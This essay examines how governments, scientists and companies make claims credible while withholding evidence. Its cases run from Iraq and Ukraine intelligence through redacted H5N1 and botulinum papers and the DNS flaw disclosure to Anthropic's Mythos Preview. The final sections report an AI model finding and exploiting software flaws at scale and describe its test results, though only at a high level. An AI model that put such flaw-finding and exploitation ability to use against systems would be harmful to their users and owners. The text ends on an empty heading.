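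According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of a military journal, had held back an article on stealth since 1978 at the Pentagon's request. On 18 August 1980, Perry offered him newer material and seemed anxious to see it in print by 21 August. Yet on 20 August, Perry briefed the committee and reminded its members that absolute secrecy was essential. ABC broadcast drawings of the aircraft that evening, and Brown held his press conference two days later.

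Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that officials had told him Carter ordered the leaks to create an excuse for the announcement. Carter denied it. The investigating subcommittee, chaired by a member of Carter's party, concluded that the administration had made the announcement to look good in an election year. The subcommittee could not establish whether the administration was also responsible for the leaks.

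The subcommittee thought the announcement had done serious damage, because official confirmation helps an adversary direct its response far more than rumours do. General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American strategic bombers, had warned that giving the Soviets years of notice would "sound the death knell" of the system. His prediction did not come true. The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Green and Long quote a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. They suggest that the Americans helped to protect the secret by feeding Soviet spies misleading technical information.

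Mahnken reports that after the F-117's deployment, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year, though it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to Brown's announcement. The aircraft was very effective in the 1991 Gulf War, and Serbian forces did not shoot one down until 1999. Brown's claim was true, though he may well have had an electoral motive for making it.

### Powell's address on Iraq

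Brown knew that the aircraft he described existed because they belonged to his own government, but a government that accuses another of holding dangerous weapons can be sincerely mistaken. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons from inspectors. According to the transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (Powell, 2003), he said that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources", but that he could not tell the Council everything. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs, but withheld the identities of his informants.

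Some of the most alarming claims concerned biological weapons. The United Nations record of the meeting mentions first-hand descriptions of at least seven mobile factories, on wheels and rails. Powell cited four informants on these factories, which sounded like solid corroboration, but the Council had no way of knowing about the problems with the underlying intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that an American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had based its conclusion that Iraq had biological weapons "almost exclusively" on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The National Security Archive adds that German intelligence refused to certify his information, and that the CIA had never had direct contact with him.

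The photographs looked more like verifiable detail, but Powell admitted that they were hard for the average person to interpret, and "hard for me". One showed a bunker at Taji with a guard post and a truck nearby, which he called sure signs of chemical munitions. Another showed bunkers without these signs on the day inspectors arrived, and the inspectors found nothing. Chemical shells would have proved Powell right, but he also took their absence as a sign of concealment, suggesting that someone had tipped Iraq off. Inspectors would also have found nothing if Iraq had no such weapons, so by Bayes' theorem this result should have lowered the odds that Iraq had them or left those odds unchanged.

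Further inspections were the best independent check available. The foreign ministers of China, Russia and France asked for more time for the inspectors, as RFE/RL reported. Aldouri (2003), Iraq's ambassador to the UN, dismissed the address in a letter as fabrications and lies, but Iraq would probably have denied the charges whether or not they were true. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and long searches afterwards found none of the weapons stockpiles that American intelligence had predicted. In 2005 a commission appointed by the White House called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

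### The warnings about Ukraine

In late 2021 the United States and Britain again asked other governments to believe a claim based on secret sources, this time that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. In early November President Joe Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to say that Washington knew about the plans, and the BBC's *Ukraine* notes that Biden did not keep the trip secret. American and British officials then began publishing Russian plans before Russia could carry them out, which RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* calls "prebuttal". In February 2022 Biden said he was "convinced" that Vladimir Putin had decided on war.

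The officials did not say how they knew. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that the United States had probably intercepted communications among Russian officials and military commanders. Publishing intercepts would have been much more persuasive, but would also have shown the Russians which channels to stop using.

Outsiders could still check more than in 2003. Russia did little to hide the troops on Ukraine's border, and commercial satellite companies published pictures of them. But the pictures could not show what Putin would do. An army meant only to frighten Ukraine into concessions might have looked much the same, at least until the final preparations. Many European governments doubted that he would invade, and so did the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, according to NDTV.

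The warnings were also easier to test than Powell's claims, because people would know within months whether Russia had invaded. But if Putin had called off the attack because of the warnings, they would have looked false, and the next warning would have been harder to believe. RUSI mentions this "boy who cried wolf" problem, which critics were already using to mock the Americans.

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, as the two governments had predicted, but they were badly wrong about what would follow. American intelligence predicted that Kyiv would fall within a week or two, according to a later report in The Intercept (2022), and the CIA was already planning to support an insurgency after a Russian victory. The Taipei Times (2026), reprinting a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, describes the episode as both a spectacular intelligence success and several failures.

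### Reputation as a substitute for proof

Iraq was one reason for the disbelief. On 3 February 2022, a State Department spokesman said that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked for evidence and recalled the weapons that had never turned up in Iraq. The spokesman essentially answered that his statement was the evidence.

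But many European officials also refused to believe that a full-scale war could happen in Europe in the twenty-first century. Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Suppose three officials hear the same warning, and all think the Americans would give one before 90% of real invasions. They differ in how likely they thought an invasion was before the warning, and in how often they expect the Americans to warn of an invasion when none is coming.

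| Estimate before the warning | Expected rate of false alarms | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |

The official in the second row trusts the Americans less because of Iraq, while the one in the third row trusts them but finds the war almost unthinkable. Both end up about equally doubtful, so the disbelief in 2022 does not by itself show how much damage Powell's address had done.

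The false alarm rate in the table is a simple measure of reputation. Like Arrow's buyer, listeners who cannot see the evidence have to go by past experience. This protects them only if a false claim would come to light and the speaker would suffer for it. Both conditions held fairly well in 2022, since everyone would see whether an invasion happened and the Americans would need their allies' trust again.

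The American government also had less reason to exaggerate than it did when Powell was making the case for a war, because Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine. An official who knew only the record would have missed this difference.

The accurate warnings about Russia's invasion of Ukraine repaired some of the damage that faulty intelligence on Iraq had done to the reputation of American and British agencies. Because the agencies discovered Russia's plans but misjudged how the war would go, listeners have good reason to believe them about an enemy's plans but much less reason to believe their military forecasts.

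### Evidence that inspectors could not pass on

A government that doubts others will take its word can show its evidence in confidence to a trusted intermediary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, often has this role, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, now does something similar for AI companies. An intermediary is most useful when it checks the evidence it receives. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. About a month later, the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

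Iran was a longer and harder case. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the agency material on what the agency called "alleged studies" by Iran. The material described a project to process uranium, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile that might have let it carry a nuclear warhead. In 2008 the agency reported that it had received much of this only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. It could show or describe some of the material to Iranian officials, who called the documents forgeries and said they could not properly answer papers they were not allowed to keep.

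The agency tried to get around this by comparing the material with other evidence, including its own inspections, records of purchases and interviews. In November 2011 it published a detailed account of its conclusions without releasing the underlying documents. It said that more than ten countries had contributed information and that the information was credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, and that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009.

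Outsiders could follow the agency's reasoning but had to trust its reading of the documents. Iran's objection had some merit, because a forger who knows what inspectors expect can produce documents that match. Agreement among ten countries also proves little if they all relied on the same source, which was part of the problem with Curveball. The agency's own inspections and interviews were therefore especially valuable.

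Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that effective verification of arms control agreements depends on sharing intelligence, even though sharing creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose another country's violations but hold back for fear of revealing their sources and methods. If so, states should be more willing to share intelligence with an international body that can keep it secret.

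To test this, Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its member states shared more with it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities worldwide fell. The first result is roughly what one would expect if fear of exposure had been holding states back. The second is harder to interpret, because many other things affect whether a country builds a secret facility, and nobody can count the facilities that remain hidden. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) extends the argument to other sensitive information, such as commercial secrets that states need to reveal to show that someone has broken international rules.

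They also found that confidential sharing has a drawback, as it gives the states that supply intelligence subtle leverage. A country with many satellites and spies can send inspectors towards its enemies' facilities and say nothing about its friends'. Even if every document it handed over were genuine, the agency would still have a misleading picture of who was breaking the rules.

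## Biology papers published, or nearly published, without their methods

In 2011, two research groups made a deadly flu virus more contagious and wrote papers explaining how. Biologists had no equivalent of the IAEA, to which governments could give documents in confidence.

Journals expect a paper to describe an experiment fully enough for others to repeat it. This helps scientists catch each other's mistakes, but a full account of how to make a virus more contagious might also help someone make a weapon. American officials asked the flu researchers to leave out their methods, then changed their minds a few months later. In 2013 a team in California published papers on a toxin without the crucial data, and their most alarming claim turned out to be wrong.

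### The bird flu papers

The virus was H5N1, or bird flu. It does not pass easily between people, but of the 615 human cases that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed by February 2013, 364 were fatal. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, recount how two groups independently produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, realised that the results might help someone cause harm only after the groups had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

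Officials referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. The board unanimously recommended that the authors publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced this on 20 December 2011, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The recommendation was not binding, but both research groups reluctantly agreed to it.

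Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals, and the board wanted governments to know that it could. In effect, it recommended publishing a proof of feasibility. Such proof mostly helped rivals in the case of the atomic bomb, but here it also helped defenders, because the virus might acquire the same ability in nature, and health officials could start preparing without knowing what Fouchier and Kawaoka had done in the laboratory. Readers of the redacted papers would also have had some reason to believe them, since two groups using different methods had reached the same result.

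### The plan for selective access

The board urged the government to set up a secure way to give the details to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need. The editors of both journals would consider redaction only if the government did so, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). Gregory Breit's committee had shared fission papers in much the same way in 1940, but this scheme would have needed to reach far more readers because flu surveillance depends on laboratories all over the world.

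Export controls almost immediately made the research harder to share. These laws restrict sending weapons-related equipment and information abroad. According to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), basic research is exempt only while scientists share it openly. By agreeing to limit who saw their results, Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption and could no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues overseas. When the board met again in March 2012, officials needed American and Dutch licences before foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised papers. The experts saw only paper copies and had to return them.

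Nobody had settled who would choose the recipients, either. Gottron and Shea list other open questions, such as who would store the details and what would stop a recipient from passing them on or publishing work that built on them. WHO also thought that some countries where bird flu circulates would become less willing to supply virus samples if only approved readers could see the results. These countries supply samples under a 2011 agreement that promises them a share of the benefits.

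Freedom-of-information law is another difficulty for any public body that holds such a file. In the California case, the lead scientist warned a journal's editors that anyone could request the withheld data under the state's Public Records Act, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014).

These problems may have been solvable. Gottron and Shea point out that the American government already vets scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens, and that it might have adapted that system with enough money. But it had only about three months before the board met again, and the health department eventually rejected selective access as infeasible for these two papers.

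### The board's partial reversal

In February 2012 WHO convened a small group of flu and public health experts, who favoured publishing both papers without redaction. Slides by Patterson (2012), an NIH official, record the view that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing redacted ones urgently. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board considered the new versions on 29 and 30 March.

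| Paper | Board's advice, December 2011 | Board's advice, March 2012 | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka | Redact (unanimous) | Publish in full (unanimous) | *Nature*, 2 May 2012 |
| Fouchier | Redact (unanimous) | Publish after scientific revisions (12 to 6) | *Science*, 22 June 2012 |

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. Fouchier had by then clarified that his virus was not highly lethal when it spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials judge which natural strains were dangerous, and worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information. They still wanted Fouchier to leave out anything further that would help someone build a highly lethal virus that could spread through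 the air.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". His virus appeared to them to be as harmful as the strain it came from. They also doubted that the details would do much good soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, and looking for the laboratory changes could then distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread.

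One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that its officials had planned a "one-sided" meeting. His letter leaked, and the news service of CIDRAP, the research centre he directs, covered it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the scientists who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves. He also wrote that the board had heard from nobody involved in frontline surveillance, and he called the classified security briefing "useless". Patterson denied any bias. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda or suggested other experts to invite, and that many members had found the briefing helpful.

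The result also depended on which options were left. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told reporters that officials had said selective sharing "wouldn't be possible", which seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, though according to the board's later draft report, officials were still looking for a way to do it. A member who thought selective access was best, full publication second best and suppression worst would have supported redaction in December and full publication in March without changing their mind about the danger. The board also had new evidence, and Gottron and Shea note that it never said how much each factor counted. Its reversal is therefore fairly weak evidence that the papers were safe to publish.

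The Dutch government still treated Fouchier's paper as subject to export controls. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that he applied for permission to submit it on 24 April, while arguing that basic research like his was exempt. His details were published about six months after the December announcement, and Kawaoka's about four and a half months after it.

The claim that H5N1 could spread between mammals held up, at least in ferrets. During the delay, outside experts could question Fouchier and read his revised paper, which changed the majority's estimate of how dangerous his virus was. The editors of *Nature* announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* still wanted an international system for sharing such details with people who needed them.

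### The toxin called "type H"

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced a new type of the toxin, the first found in more than 40 years. They called it type H and reported that none of the antitoxins for the seven known types could neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence, which a skilled person could have used to make the toxin. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the researchers themselves proposed withholding the sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* planned to publish it once an antitoxin existed.

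The government had not endorsed the secrecy, although the journal's editors gave that impression when they wrote that the authors had "received approval" after consulting several federal agencies. Korch (2014) wrote on behalf of the US health department, in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, that officials had neither reviewed the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence.

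Officials had wanted the bacteria so that they could test the stockpiled antitoxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011, NPR found, and officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012. That September an NIH official told Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if there were only more talks and letters. Arnon worried a great deal about leaks. He told the journal's editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information, in case hackers looked for it. When Andreas Rummel, a German toxin researcher, asked for the sequence, Arnon suggested searching Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

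The CDC finally received the strain in January 2014. By December its scientists had found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, A and F, and antibodies against type A worked on it. Also in December, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew about the CDC's early results, published the sequence. The bacteria had to be sequenced again because California had never released its sequence. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published their full study in June 2015.

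The original team's mistake may have been understandable. Susan Maslanka, who led the new study, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older antitoxin that might have been weaker, though she called this a guess. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, adds that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. The toxin was therefore unusual but treatable, contrary to the 2013 papers.

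### How much the secrecy delayed the correction

The CDC waited more than two years for the bacteria, then reached its main result in less than a year. If California had sent them promptly in 2011, the CDC could probably have finished the same tests before the papers came out, and Arnon's team would have had a much less frightening discovery to report.

California was withholding the sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. The national stockpile already held a suitable one, but other laboratories could not find that out while California kept both the bacteria and the sequence.

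Specialists could still criticise what was in print. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, argued that the published experiments pointed to a hybrid of known types, and asked whether the authors had checked that their antitoxins worked properly. He was right about the hybrid, and if Maslanka's guess is correct, he was also right to ask about the antitoxins. But Johnson had asked for the strain or the sequence and received neither, so he could not test his explanation.

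Leaving the sequence out of the journal probably did less harm than keeping the bacteria in one laboratory. California could have given the CDC the strain in 2011 without publishing anything. But the missing sequence delayed other researchers. Rummel said that even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients poisoned by the new toxin.

### Whether redaction protects the public or slows its defenders

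The argument for redaction is that it allows time to prepare. David Relman, a member of the biosecurity board, argued in an editorial published with the 2013 papers that scientists needed an option between publishing everything and having the government classify the research, because classification could hinder work on treatments. He accepted that the benefit would be temporary and warned that withholding data casually or often would endanger research. A California health official told Scientific American that even partial publication would speed up work on an antitoxin.

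Several current and former members of the biosecurity board, including Imperiale and Osterholm, shared Relman's view. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013), they commended the journal and Arnon's team for their prudence. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the data to confirm the work, but had no answer.

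Johnson and Rummel thought the secrecy mainly obstructed the people who would have to deal with the toxin. Rummel also doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a new weapon. Leonard Smith, of the US Army's infectious disease institute, said that with earlier access "we could have had a jump on things", although he respected Arnon's judgment. WHO's experts had made a broader version of this argument about bird flu, where the people who would have to respond included health officials in many countries.

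A scientist who reviewed one of the toxin papers for the journal agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it. The reviewer suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier made a similar point in Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*, asking "Why rush now?" The journal's deputy editor replied that other scientists needed to know about the discovery. Waiting would have spared the public a false alarm only if California had used the time to let someone else test the claim.

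The biosecurity board's draft report of November 2012 proposed four signs that flu research might need restricted publication:

1. It produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Someone could misuse the work with little extra information and readily available skills and materials.

The board expected its advice to apply to other infectious agents too. Under the third test, type H seemed a strong candidate for secrecy, but only because of an experiment that no other laboratory had been able to repeat. Other laboratories are unlikely to catch a mistake of this kind, because the more alarming a result is, the stronger the case for withholding what they would need to check it.

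The delay to the CDC's tests is well documented, but nobody can say whether withholding the sequence prevented an attack. Even so, California did not necessarily have to publish the sequence in 2013, since it could have given other laboratories what they needed in confidence. In 2015 Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board, praised the journal for publishing the warning without the dangerous details, but thought that California should have shared the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and the sequence under confidentiality agreements. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has since proposed reporting tiers for biological evaluations of AI models, which also require deciding who should see what.

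Keim also suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that every restriction could have an expiry date. Other laboratories can't easily tell whether a scientist who refuses to share is worried about safety or about competition. A third party with no competing research would have less reason to withhold the data, and an expiry date would limit how long a mistaken warning could go unchecked.

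## Software flaws announced before they were fixed

Software security researchers already set time limits on secrecy, as Keim suggested for the toxin data. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the program's maintainers, then keeps quiet while they write a fix, or patch. If they take too long, the researcher publishes anyway, typically after 90 days. An agreed period like this, in which those who know the details withhold them so that defenders can prepare, is called an embargo.

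The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry. But an ordinary embargo hides even the existence of the flaw, which works only if a few people can fix it by themselves. When thousands of organisations must install a patch, someone has to tell them the patch is urgent before it is safe to explain why.

### Kaminsky's flaw in the internet's address system

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website or to intercept their email. The flaw was in the design of DNS itself, so companies throughout the industry had to fix their products.

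Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky explained the problem in 20 seconds, and Vixie asked him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. A flaw that can be explained so quickly is hard to disclose in part, because a useful hint may give away most of it.

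On 31 March, engineers from the main vendors and people from the US government met secretly at Microsoft's campus in Redmond. Some had boarded their flights without knowing what the flaw was. Kaminsky showed them an attack that took over a server in less than 10 seconds, as Boing Boing's *How Dan Kaminsky broke and fixed DNS* (2008) recounts. Franck and colleagues had wanted this kind of proof for the atomic bomb, but Kaminsky's audience needed to know the method anyway.

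CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, then contacted about 150 vendors. Its first message was a survey to find out which of them had written their own DNS software, and it gave no details of the flaw (Faber, 2008). A second message gave the technical explanation.

Attackers often discover a flaw by studying the patch for it, so the vendors chose a fix that disguised the problem and all released it on 8 July. Kaminsky announced a serious flaw the same day and asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public for 30 days. He promised to explain everything on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

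Some well-known researchers did not believe him. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote that he was "doubting there's really any meat to this DNS security announcement". Dino Dai Zovi thought it looked like the work of "someone with a vested interest", since the mystery was good publicity for the Black Hat talk. The patch also caused trouble with some corporate firewalls, and system administrators complained that they couldn't judge whether it was worth the disruption without knowing what it prevented.

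Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek and Dai Zovi on a conference call, and both changed their minds. They made good trusted intermediaries because they understood the subject and had already doubted him in public. Experts in that position are unlikely to endorse a false claim, so their word was much better evidence than his own.

The call also meant that more people knew the secret. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought silence did more harm than open discussion, published a guess about the flaw. Matasano, which knew the details, then posted a confirmation, as eWeek reported at the time. The page soon came down, but copies had already spread. Within days a public testing tool included working attacks, and someone used the flaw against AT&T's servers to display a fake Google home page with the attacker's advertisements.

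The details stayed out of public view for only 13 of the 30 days, and they probably would not have remained secret much longer without the leak. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. DNS was 25 years old by then, and attacks of the same general type dated back to at least 1989. Knowing that a serious flaw existed and having a patch to study probably made the flaw much easier to find.

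Kaminsky's claim was true. By early August, according to his own figures, internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers and 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched their systems, though 30% to 40% of DNS servers were still vulnerable. Much of the credit belongs to the three months of complete secrecy before 8 July, which let vendors write their patches without racing anyone. The 30 days of silence requested afterward depended on people who had never agreed to it.

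### Project Zero's early notices

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now routinely makes much smaller announcements. It gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, users get another 30 days to install the patch before Project Zero publishes the details. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would try an extra step. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero announces who received the report, which product it concerns, when the team filed it and when the 90 days run out. It releases no technical details until the deadline.

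The notices are mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. A chipmaker might fix a flaw in its code, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update. A manufacturer that sees a notice about the chip can ask the chipmaker for the fix. The public can also see how long the process takes.

Willis argues that this won't help attackers, because everyone already assumes that any moderately complex system has flaws. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about proof of feasibility. Kaminsky's announcement told researchers something they didn't know, whereas few attackers would be surprised to learn that Apple's image software has a bug. (One entry on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of notices, concerns that software. The team filed the report on 30 October 2026 and the deadline is 28 January 2027.)

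A notice still reveals that a skilled team has recently found something in a particular product. That hint becomes more useful as searching for flaws takes less effort, and AI has greatly reduced that effort. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the policy. Readers at least don't have to trust Project Zero for long, because the details normally follow within a few months.

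### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had so far patched less than 1% of the flaws.

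Anthropic was withholding both the details of the flaws and the model that found them. The details would lose most of their value to attackers once people had installed the patches. But the model could go on finding new flaws, so patching the known ones would not make it safe to release.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could search their own software for flaws first. Anthropic (2026) lists Apple, Amazon Web Services, and its AI competitors Google and Microsoft among the launch partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

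Carlini and colleagues were fairly open about their method. They gave copies of the model a program's source code on a machine cut off from the internet, and asked in a short paragraph for a security flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. They had not trained the model specifically for this work, and attributed its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, rivals learned relatively little from the announcement about what was feasible, since any company improving its models' general coding ability was already heading in the same direction.

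Mythos Preview far outperformed Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already patched the flaws. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the target was a test version without some of Firefox's normal defences, so these were not 181 ways to attack an ordinary user. Even sceptical commentators repeated the number without this caveat.

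### How a hash commitment works

Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published 15 hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Suppose a consultant discovers that a museum's weak point is its alarm wire, and wants to be able to prove later that she knew this, without helping thieves now. A toy version works like this:

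1. The consultant writes down the secret, WIRE, and replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet: 23, 9, 18, 5.
2. She multiplies the first number by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, then adds the results: 23 + 18 + 54 + 20 = 115.
3. She publishes the number 115.
4. After the museum has replaced the wire, she publishes the word WIRE. Anyone can repeat the sum and get 115.

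If she claimed instead that her secret had been LOCK, people would calculate 95 instead of 115 and catch her. But she could still cheat with this toy function, because DESK also gives 115. If thieves walked in past the front desk, she could claim to have predicted that. Thieves could also calculate the number for every four-letter word and list the ones that give 115.

Real hash functions are designed to prevent both tricks. The version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used in April has 2²²⁴ possible outputs, a number with 68 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from an output to the document, or to find two documents with the same output. The secret document must also be too detailed to guess, as a full report of a software flaw normally is.

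If Anthropic publishes a document that matches one of its hashes, the match proves that Anthropic had the document when the hash appeared and has not changed it since. The match doesn't prove that the flaw is real or severe, which other people have to establish by testing it, or that Mythos Preview found it, since an employee or another model could have done so. A hash proves even less before the document appears, and Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the committed files "could be empty". A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, can show that a claim about a secret is true.

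On 7 April the hashes were almost worthless as evidence, because a company with no flaws to report could also have published 15 strings of characters. They made lying riskier, since Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. But Anthropic decided when to send each report, so outsiders did not know when the 135 days would end.

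Hashes also leave room for cherry-picking. Someone could commit to 100 guesses and reveal only the five that turned out to be right. A complete, permanent list of hashes guards against this. Anthropic now keeps one, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash and marks the ones it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell whether the finding was a false alarm or a duplicate.

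The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. A sceptic should go by the day the hash first appeared in public.

### What outsiders could check in April

A few of the flaws already had patches, so anyone with the skill could study them. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, though Carlini and colleagues said it was not critical and would be hard to exploit. These examples showed that the model could find real flaws that people had missed for years. But Anthropic had chosen them, so they were weak evidence about the thousands of others.

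Anthropic had also paid security contractors to examine 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's estimate of how serious the flaw was in 89% of cases, but the public could not verify this figure.

The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

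The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish the other simulation, "Cooling Tower".

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

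AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing partners were using the newer version. Some people had said that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview, but they relied partly on results from the weaker, earlier version. An independent test may therefore be less informative if the tester receives a different version from the one in use.

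AISI's results made it much more credible that Anthropic had an unusually capable model. They provided no evidence about the number of flaws, because AISI tested the model on its own systems and did not examine Anthropic's findings. Such tests also depend on the company's cooperation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before release.

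### Which governments and rivals heard first

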